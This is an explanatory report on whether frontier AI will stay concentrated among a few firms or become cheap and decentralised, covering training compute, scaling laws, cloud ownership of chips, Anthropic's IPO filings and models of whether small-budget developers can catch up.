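# Will general-purpose AI stay concentrated in a few large providers, or become low-energy and decentralised?

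## What exactly is being forecast?

General-purpose AI models are programs that can do many tasks, such as writing code, summarising documents or answering questions about chemistry. Other companies can build them into their own products. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, make the most capable ("frontier") models, which takes enormous amounts of data, specialised chips and electricity. Some people who study the industry expect the best models to keep coming from whoever can spend the most. Others expect capable AI to get cheap enough that many organisations will build it and run it on modest machines, using far less energy.

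The second forecast usually combines low energy use with decentralisation. Luccioni, climate lead at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, hopes for a future in which many organisations develop smaller, more efficient models and people use them more frugally (*AI Doesn't Need More Energy*, 2025). Neil Thompson, who directs the research group MIT FutureTech, compares two futures in slides on the World Bank's website. If only big models are capable, a few companies or countries dominate, and AI is expensive and has a large environmental footprint. If small models are capable too, the technology spreads widely, including to cybercriminals, and the footprint drops a lot.

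This forecast combines at least four predictions, some of which could come true while others fail. Distinguishing them requires some background on how a model is made.

### Training, running and counting

A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set by training. In the first stage of training, the model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, this stage takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips weeks or months. Further training fits the model to particular uses. Inference means running the finished model, which happens each time someone asks it for something.

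Whoever has a model's weights can run the model and modify it. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and such a model is called open-weight even if its training data and code stay secret. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple way to estimate it. To process one token, a model does about two operations per parameter: a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights costs about twice that, so four more. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, this gives:

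training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Leading models are trained on around 15 trillion tokens of text, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). Training a model with 70 billion parameters on that much text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a little below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act starts to presume that a model poses "systemic risk". The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is more than 15 times the compute in this example.

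The formula is rough. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also uses it, but deals separately with the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which the formula leaves out. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these N should count only the weights in use.

The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the computation needed to run a model. Inference needs only the first two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, a tiny fraction of what the training run used. But a popular service can quickly reach 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on, and by then inference has used as much computation as training did.

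### Why more compute has bought more ability

Developers had evidence that larger models would perform better when they started spending hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their "loss", a score of how badly a model predicts text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute increased. Such regularities are called scaling laws, and they let a company estimate how good a model will be before paying for it.

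The curve is also very flat. With the exponent in that paper (0.05), ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take roughly a million times the compute. Later estimates of the compute needed are lower. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the best-known of these, from 2022, and finds that halving a model's error still takes around 90 times the compute.

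Some companies keep scaling up because the gains are predictable, but each gain costs more than the last, which is why some people expect everyone else to catch up. So far the spending has continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year, that a frontier run costs around $500 million in computation, and that the next generation will likely need $1 billion to $10 billion.

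Scaling laws are observed patterns and could stop holding. They also predict loss rather than usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, for example, even though, according to the same report, its improvements were in line with the laws. More recently, developers have got much of their progress from further training after the first stage and from letting models work longer on each question, both of which also use compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* reproduces an OpenAI chart in which a model's score on a mathematics contest climbs steadily with compute, both in training and in use. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal increase in score requires multiplying the compute again.

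### Four predictions in one

With the terms in place, the forecast of small, widely spread, low-energy AI comes down to four questions:

1. Who trains the models: a few rich firms, or many independent developers?
2. Who holds the weights: only the developer, or anyone who downloads them?
3. Where do models run: in big data centres, or on phones, laptops and office servers?
4. How much energy does AI use, per task and in total?

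Access to a model can spread while control over training stays concentrated, as with Meta's Llama models. Meta trained them itself, then let people download the weights. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent $18 billion on AI chips in 2024. If a company like Meta stops publishing weights, people can go on using and modifying the old ones, but most of them cannot afford to train the successor.

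Open weights do not determine where a model runs. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialised chips, which typically sit in large clusters and which most people or organisations cannot afford. People may well use a downloadable model through someone else's data centre.

In the first question, "decentralised" can describe two very different arrangements, which Kryś and colleagues propose calling distributed and decentralised training. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5. Companies do this largely because the biggest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, and it is hard to find that much power in one place. In decentralised training, many independent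 parties contribute their own machines over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge. The standard example is INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model from the startup Prime Intellect, though as of 2025 no project had completely eliminated central coordination.

The two use the same technique, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites merge their copies only occasionally (every 38 minutes for INTELLECT-1). Their political implications are opposite. Distributed training helps the largest firms get around limits on their power supply, and Kryś and colleagues expect it to reinforce those firms' lead. A count of locations will therefore show AI spreading out even though a count of owners won't.

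Low energy use is the part of the forecast least tied to the rest. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues for decentralising AI to "rebalance energy demands", moving consumption from giant data centres to local machines and local power. That would relieve the grid around a data centre, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce total consumption, because a local machine can easily be less efficient.

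Even the energy per question depends on more than the model. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites estimates for one long prompt, with 10,000 tokens in and 1,500 out. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that anyone can download, used about 29 watt-hours when its Chinese developer ran it and about 7 when Microsoft's cloud service ran the same weights. GPT-4o, a closed model, used about 3. The comparison with GPT-4o is not quite like for like, because R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers.

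Energy per task is also different from total energy use. If a task comes to need a tenth of the energy and people do twenty times as many, total use doubles. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Varoquaux and colleagues give an example from AI. AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Researchers responded by buying more graphics chips rather than spending less, and training recent language models takes millions of chip-hours. One case can't show that every efficiency gain raises total use, but it does show that a fall in energy per task is weak evidence about the total.

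### Who expects what

Critics of "bigger is better" mostly argue that concentration is a choice, and that researchers, buyers and governments could choose differently, rather than forecasting that they will. Varoquaux and colleagues give examples of smaller models working well. In one study of hospital records, logistic regression, a statistical method much older than modern AI, did as well as deep learning. A robot that could serve dishes used learning systems as small as an 11-million-parameter network, which takes up 22 megabytes. On many standard tests, scores level off as models grow. They say large models dominate partly because reviewers ask for large experiments and prestigious benchmarks favour size.

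Cloud-computing companies also have a commercial interest in large-scale AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, observes that the industry settled on large-scale AI during a decade when these companies dominated the leading labs. They can afford huge models more easily than smaller rivals can. They also profit from the pursuit of size, which makes other developers dependent on their services, as the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes.

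The hospital and robot examples are good evidence that plenty of useful work needs no general-purpose model, but weak evidence that a small general-purpose model can match a frontier one, which is much harder. The more recent *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes from this line of work that scaling up should not always be the default, but should not always be discouraged either.

Continued concentration would not refute the critics, since people may go on choosing it. A better test is what happens when the incentives change. The critics' case would be stronger if large buyers moved most of their routine work to small models and lost nothing they cared about. If a public laboratory with no cloud business still found that it had to build ever-larger models to be useful, that would weaken their case.

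Others expect the gap between large and small developers to narrow whether or not anyone chooses that outcome. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a company that keeps increasing its spending with a developer on a fixed budget of $1,000. Chips and algorithms improve for both. The company pulls ahead at first, but because each further gain costs it more, the gap in loss peaks and then closes. The argument assumes that everyone is training models to predict the same fixed body of human text, and the paper acknowledges uncertainty about models that learn from their own trial and error or from data they generate themselves. The evidence is also mixed. On a broad knowledge test, the best models at a fixed low price per token had moved closer to the leading models, but the gap looked constant or growing when models were grouped by parameter count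 instead.

A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, some of whom had made the original claim, narrowed it by showing that the answer depends on what one measures. They imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. Cheap models eventually become good enough for this engineer, since no code can be more than 100% right. The other wants to hand over the longest job the AI can finish, so a bigger model may always be worth having. A shrinking gap on a test with a maximum score is therefore poor evidence of levelling, because the leading models cannot score above the maximum. A shrinking gap in the length of job a model can finish would be much better evidence. So would a fall in the extra revenue that extra compute brings in, because the gap in spending might then close.

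Diminishing returns have misled forecasters before. An earlier report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described initial signs that such returns were dampening the drive for ever-larger models, but compute kept growing. A company that believes a slightly better model is worth billions will keep spending even when costs rise steeply.

The people who run the leading AI firms are among those who expect scale to keep a few firms ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy", a remark Luccioni quotes to dispute. Kryś and colleagues argue more carefully that training methods that need less communication change how developers can use chips, but don't reduce how many chips a strong model needs. A large company can also adopt any technique that a small one publishes, while keeping its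 own discoveries secret.

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes this forecast harder to score. It is a cheap way to catch up, and it makes small developers look close to the leaders. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it can't directly push the frontier forward. A cheap model that matches last year's best through distillation is evidence that access is spreading, but not much evidence about whether its developer could have matched it independently.

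A frontier-level model that many small contributors had trained from scratch would be the strongest evidence against the scale camp. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that this could happen if developers can break training into pieces that suit consumer hardware. The argument depends mostly on that condition. The first models trained over the internet had around 10 billion parameters and did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, although their developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked.

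Some forecasters expect parts of the market to decentralise while others stay concentrated. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* predicts that distilled models needing little compute will run on local devices, while compute-heavy reasoning will run in a few central sites. If that is right, most people could have a capable model on their phone while a handful of firms still did the training and total electricity use kept rising.

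## Why do so few firms make the most capable models?

To make a frontier model, a company needs chips, data centres to house them, enough money for a very expensive training run, and customers who will eventually cover the costs. A few firms lead in each of these areas, though they are not always the same firms.

### Who controls each stage

The American company Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, account for most of the rest. These shares come from *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a short trade-site item that appears to draw on the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch doesn't sell chips, but it has to infer sales from company accounts and analysts' reports. It is most confident about its figures for Nvidia and least confident about those for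 Amazon. Manufacturing is more concentrated than design, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon all rely on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, to make most of their advanced chips.

World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to the same source. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity at any moment is less than a year old. A company can therefore stay ahead only if it can keep buying chips, and a newcomer with enough money can build up a large share in a year or two.

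Most of the buyers are cloud companies, which run huge data centres and rent out computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The institute's newsletter puts Epoch AI's figure at about two-thirds, so the exact level is uncertain. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, and around three quarters of Google's share runs on its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The other four buy mostly from Nvidia, which depends on them in turn. Its top four or five customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

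Firms can train frontier models without owning the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, although OpenAI and Anthropic were adding capacity faster than the world as a whole. A global shortage of chips alone therefore can't explain why so few firms are at the frontier.

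The most frequently quoted sales figure is that three providers account for 88% of the language model access that US enterprises buy. Hrant Kostanyan repeated it in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (September 2026) as a reason to support open-weight models. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops such models and would gain if governments took the advice.

The number originally comes from Menlo Ventures, which Kostanyan credits. Menlo is a venture-capital firm with a different interest, since it owns a stake in Anthropic. Menlo's *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) puts Anthropic first, with 40%, followed by OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. Menlo and a research firm surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 and asked what share of their AI work went to each model. Menlo then weighted the answers by the size of each business's use and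 checked them against published accounts where it could.

The 88% is an estimate of spending in one country, and it was ten months old when Kostanyan used it. It covers only access through an API, the connection that lets one company's software use another company's model, so it may leave out businesses that run downloaded models on their own servers.

In September 2025 data from Langfuse (2025), which sells software for monitoring AI applications, OpenAI had a 55% share, Google 13% and Anthropic only 7%. Their combined share was about 76%, down from 90% a year earlier. By contrast, Menlo estimates that the same three firms' share rose from 69% in 2023 to 88% in 2025. Neither sample represents the whole market. The three firms had at least three quarters of the total in both samples in 2025, but we can't reliably tell from these data which firm leads or whether their combined share is growing.

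### Why size lowers costs

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people go on to use it. After that it pays a much smaller amount for each answer. The average cost of a million tokens is then:

average cost = (training cost ÷ millions of tokens sold) + cost of serving a million tokens

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving a million tokens costs $1. The first figure is the low end of the forecast for the next generation of models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the second is an invented round number.

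| Tokens sold | Training cost per million | Serving cost per million | Average cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 1,000 trillion | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 10,000 trillion | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.10 |

A company that sells 1,000 trillion tokens at $3 per million makes a profit of $1 billion, enough to pay for another training run of the same size. A rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the sales loses $800 million at the same price, so it has to either find an investor to fund its next model or drop out.

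Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. Piped water is the usual example. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable AI models tends towards natural monopoly, but they expected fierce competition among less capable models.

Yet several firms compete at the frontier, perhaps partly because a monopolist's cost advantage is small in a large market. In the table, a company with half the sales in a market of 10,000 trillion tokens has an average cost of $1.20 per million tokens, only ten cents more than a monopolist would have. If training costs stayed the same, a growing market would have room for more and more developers.

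Training costs have risen. If the training run costs $10 billion, the top of the same report's range, the company with half the sales is a dollar per million tokens worse off than a monopolist. Developers choose how much to spend on training, and they have reason to spend more in a bigger market because a better model can win more customers. Economists call this kind of spending an endogenous sunk cost because firms set its level themselves and can't get the money back. It can keep the number of competitors small even when the market becomes very large.

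The argument depends on customers caring a lot about having the best model. Menlo Ventures thinks they do in demanding work such as coding, where it expects users to pay more for better performance. If most customers were content with a good enough model, the leaders would have less reason to keep raising their spending, and smaller firms wouldn't have to spend as much to keep up.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

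Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its finances before it went public in November 2026. It gave its results for July to September in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2.

Anthropic's figures for the first half of the year show how the fixed cost compares with the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of about $16.3 billion and spending of $2.4 billion on serving models, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. It lists another $9.7 billion for research computing, but this is probably the total for research and serving together. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports $5.6 billion for all computing in the second quarter, so if the two half-year figures were separate, computing would have used up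 the company's whole first-quarter budget and left nothing for salaries.

Excluding serving, Anthropic's research computing comes to about $7.3 billion, or 45 cents per dollar of revenue. A rival with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend about $4.50 per dollar of revenue to do the same research. This real case follows the same pattern as the table, but a research budget pays for many experiments as well as the final training run, and a rival might manage with fewer experiments.

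Serving customers cost more in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, which was about twelve times its revenue in the same months of 2025, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. In its filing, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company mainly blames $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic still made money before such charges and stock-based pay, but that its margin shrank from 19% to 15%. The table holds the serving cost at $1 however much the company sells, but when chips are scarce, a company that grows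 faster than it planned pays more for each extra customer.

The quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion looks far worse but has little to do with the cost of making models. An accounting adjustment for financing agreements made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss over the first nine months of the year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

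To avoid short-term prices, Anthropic has signed contracts on a scale that few companies could match. Its November 2 filing listed about $895 billion in future commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. About half of the total falls due before the end of 2030 and the rest mostly between 2031 and 2045, so the total does not reflect Anthropic's current spending.

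These contracts put newcomers at a disadvantage by reserving chips, buildings and power years in advance. A company that starts today has to wait or pay the short-term price, which was high enough to help push a business with $17 billion in quarterly revenue into a loss. This is also why newcomers can struggle to rent AI chips cheaply even when there are plenty in the world.

The contracts also make Anthropic dependent on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its computing power, invest in it, buy its models and sell rival AI products. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first and could learn about its business from what it orders. It also has deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. To depend less on its competitors, it plans to lease dedicated data centres for $125.2 billion over five years, as Forlini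 describes. Anthropic is a leading developer of frontier models but, unlike Google, doesn't control the chips and data centres behind them.

Long contracts for computing power could eventually help newcomers, though. Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave at little notice, while the company must pay for much of its computing power whether or not it uses it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that for this reason Anthropic plans around a pessimistic growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. If demand fell short across the industry, companies would have spare capacity they had already paid for, and might rent it cheaply to rivals who can't get it today.

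Revenue alone doesn't yet pay for the next model. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, most of which came from investors, and its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft, according to a leaked financial statement discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors pay for the next model because they expect revenue later. A newcomer with no customers can also compete if it can persuade someone to put in tens of billions of dollars.

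### What could loosen the leaders' hold

Competition has begun to lower prices. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, but its total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

Businesses that use models through an API can also switch providers, often without rebuilding their products. Some products, such as the coding tool Cursor, let programmers choose among several companies' models and try new ones as soon as they come out. OpenAI's share of enterprise use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by the middle of 2025, according to Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users disliking several of its models while OpenAI's new one impressed them.

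But by Menlo's figures, the business OpenAI lost went mostly to Anthropic and Google, so switching has changed the order of the leaders more than their number. Anthropic is also trying to make switching harder by offering lower prices to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years. Its existing customers have shown little wish to leave so far. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total.

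Staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Menlo estimates that it overtook OpenAI among American businesses within about four years. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and by the end of 2025 Epoch AI counted it among the five frontier developers with the most computing power. This is good evidence that leading firms' positions are not secure, but much weaker evidence that the frontier is becoming cheap to reach, since both newcomers raised and spent enormous sums to get there. Open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months, put more pressure on prices for less demanding work.

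Governments could also provide the computing power themselves. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, the news agency Xinhua reported. That is roughly half of what Anthropic alone has to pay its suppliers in one year, and many users would share the computing power. It could greatly help universities and smaller companies, but a public laboratory would not match the leaders unless governments gave most of the computing power to one project and kept paying for upgrades.

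### Do the leaders' own models keep them ahead?

These pressures take time, and the leaders' advantage may grow faster. They can use their strongest models for research before anyone else can buy access to them. If those models speed up development of the next model, the leading company extends its lead.

Anthropic warned in its November filing that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz interprets the October version to mean that AI that builds better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But a company selling shares has reasons to talk this way. Its lawyers want to disclose every possible risk, and its investors may find this one exciting. The warning is also a forecast based on internal estimates, so it can't show that the acceleration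 has already happened.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

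But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later said in an interview that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported on November 29.

Both statements could be true. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, AI help might be what keeps progress steady, so its contribution could be large even if the trend doesn't change. The lab may also have come to rely on its models more between the report and the interview. Still, the October report is the better guide to how large the effect had been up to then, because it is based on measurements, while the interview is an executive's description of the lab's own work.

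Whether faster research would give a company a lasting lead depends on how much faster it is and how long the company keeps the model to itself. If a company used a new model privately for four months, and its research went 20% faster than it would with the models its rivals can buy, it would do 4.8 months' work in that time and gain a little over three weeks. Its rivals would get the same help once it released the model. Even three such rounds in a year would add less than two and a half months to its lead, which a rival could make up with one good idea or a larger training run.

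If the private model tripled the speed of research, the lab would do twelve months of work in the same four months, gaining eight, and would start the next round with a much stronger model than anyone else's. Rivals might never catch up by buying the older version. Google's October finding is far from this case, but Anthropic's warning suggests the company thinks something like it could happen soon.

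Computing power limits both cases. An AI system can suggest a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but the experiments have to run on chips, and the firms with long-term computing contracts have the most chips. Automated research would make those contracts more valuable, and a small developer with an equally capable model would still have to wait for its results.

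## Does the falling cost of training let small developers catch up?

Training keeps getting cheaper, so a developer that can't buy as many chips as the leaders may need fewer of them. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to chips that perform more operations per dollar each year and to better algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. Both improvements help small developers, but they also help the richest companies.

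Cheaper training therefore has two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that all developers, including those with the largest budgets, can reach higher performance than before for the same money.

They illustrate this with three developers: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget that isn't trying to lead, and an individual. Their budgets stay fixed, they all get the same efficiency gains, and each can use only the models it trains itself. An ability called "Capability X" appears once a model performs well enough. At first nobody can train a model that has it. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor can, after a second the company can, and after a third the individual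 can. By then the large investor's newest models are far better than Capability X requires.

Large investors usually reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones. Others gain the same abilities as costs fall, but the large investors keep their lead. Falling costs also make a legal threshold fixed in FLOP less meaningful over time.

Sometimes the lead shrinks. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger budget now barely improves them. In other cases even a tiny lead is valuable. For example, a slightly faster trading algorithm can take the whole profit from a mispriced share. Pilz and colleagues drew their curves only as illustrations, so we can't use their framework to estimate how long catching up takes.

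### A $1,000 budget against a growing one

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues put numbers on the race. They start from a scaling law that links a model's loss L to its training compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model can get its loss below 1.7, because part of human text is unpredictable. More compute can reduce the loss above that, called excess loss.

They then assume that each year chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much, and the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57. The spending figure is the fivefold yearly growth in the compute of the largest models divided by the 1.4 that chips contribute. That fivefold growth has continued, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November.

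A developer with a constant budget thus gets 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times as much effective compute each year, and the leader gets about 14 times as much. Suppose both start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 FLOP. After t years the gap in loss between them is:

gap = 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

Both begin with 0.85 of excess loss. Each year the small developer removes about 19% of what it has left and the leader removes about 34%. The leader pulls ahead until it has little left to remove, and then the small developer gains on it. Setting the slope of the gap to zero gives the turning point:

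t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

| Year | Leader's budget | Leader's loss | Loss on $1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.26 | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 1.92 | 2.12 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.81 | 1.99 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.71 | 1.80 | 0.09 |

In year ten the leader outspends its rival 336,000 to one and has a loss only 0.09 lower.

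The models are converging, but after ten years, at a gap of 0.09, they are still easy to tell apart. The same paper has a formula for how much text an ideal observer, who can see the probability each model gives to every token, would need to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts better. The observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak gap of 0.20 and about 30, or a couple of sentences, at 0.09.

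The timing also depends on the exponent. With the flatter curve that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the gap takes about ten years to peak. The years are counted from when the small budget was enough to train a leading model, which for $1,000 was about 2017. On the main estimate, $1,000 models have been gaining on frontier models since about 2020, but few people who have used both would say so. Either loss is a poor guide to usefulness or one of the growth rates is wrong, and there is evidence for both.

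People who only want to run a model do much better in this analysis. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget for inference runs a model nine times larger each year. A model ten times larger normally takes about a hundred times the training compute, because developers increase the training text along with the model. The training compute behind the models a user can run therefore grows very fast, and the gap disappears once the budget covers the largest model available. The assumed rate is plausible, because *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. But these users still depend on someone else to train the model and sell or publish it.

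This helps to explain why the paper's data were mixed. The gap narrowed among models at a fixed low price (50 cents to $1 per million tokens), but this comparison tests access, since it includes models from any developer. The gap didn't narrow when models were compared by parameter count, which is a rough test of training on a small budget. For models with 7 billion parameters, the theory predicts that the gap will peak around 2027, yet the largest gap in the data came in 2023 and 2024. Gundlach and colleagues call these data inconclusive. Parameter count is also a poor proxy for compute, because developers often train small models on extra text or distil them from larger ones.

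They also have doubts about the theory, for three reasons. A model that learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and gets rewarded for what works, can acquire skills that human text doesn't contain. A tiny difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, only a few tokens in a large body of text depend on knowing arithmetic, so learning it barely changes the average. And in a contest, an opponent with more compute can look for the situations its rival handles badly.

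### When there is no top score

A year later, Fogelson and colleagues asked which measures of ability have this property of convergence. Let P(C) be a model's performance with effective compute C, and assume that performance changes smoothly and never falls as C rises. The small developer's compute grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, both above 1, from the same start C₀. They call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually vanishes for every such a, b and C₀:

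P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

Their first theorem is that a measure P is meek if it has a ceiling, meaning a fixed number M such that P(C) ≤ M for every C. The two developers' scores never fall and cannot pass the ceiling, so both approach the same highest value.

The other theorem covers measures without a ceiling. Such a measure is meek if and only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

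P(C) ÷ log log C → 0 as C → ∞

(Technically, the slope of P against log log C must eventually only rise or only fall.) The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀, and their ratio approaches log b ÷ log a as t grows. Taking logarithms again turns this ratio into a difference, which approaches a constant. With the growth rates in the $1,000 example, that constant is about 0.66, so if the score equalled log log C, the gap between the two developers' scores would settle at about 0.66.

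Raising compute (C) from 10^20 to 10^30 FLOP, a ten-billion-fold increase, raises log log C only from 3.8 to 4.2. For practical purposes, then, small developers catch up only where there is a maximum score.

The same ability can often be measured in both ways. Suppose a model gets each step of a task wrong with probability ε. The longest task it can finish half the time then has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, but the longest task grows from 69 steps to 693. A software engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible job therefore sees a much larger improvement than one who checks the AI's code every few hours.

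Fogelson and colleagues apply this to a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The length of software task that leading models finish half the time, counted in hours of human work, has doubled about every seven months. They compare the frontier with a developer that keeps the effective compute budget of GPT-4 from 2023 and gains only from better chips and algorithms. This developer moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these values:

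| Years after GPT-4 | Longest task, frontier | Longest task, fixed budget | Success on a 4-hour task, frontier | Success on a 4-hour task, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.9% | 92% |

Between years five and ten, the first engineer sees the gap shrink from 46 percentage points to 8, while the second sees the frontier's advantage in task length grow from about 14-fold to more than 200-fold.

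Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, and nobody knows whether a seven-month doubling time can last a decade. The "meek" developer here is also well funded. Pilz and colleagues cite a figure of up to $100 million for what GPT-4 reportedly cost. And the theorems describe what happens eventually, but the gap has to open before it closes, and the years in between could matter more than the eventual outcome.

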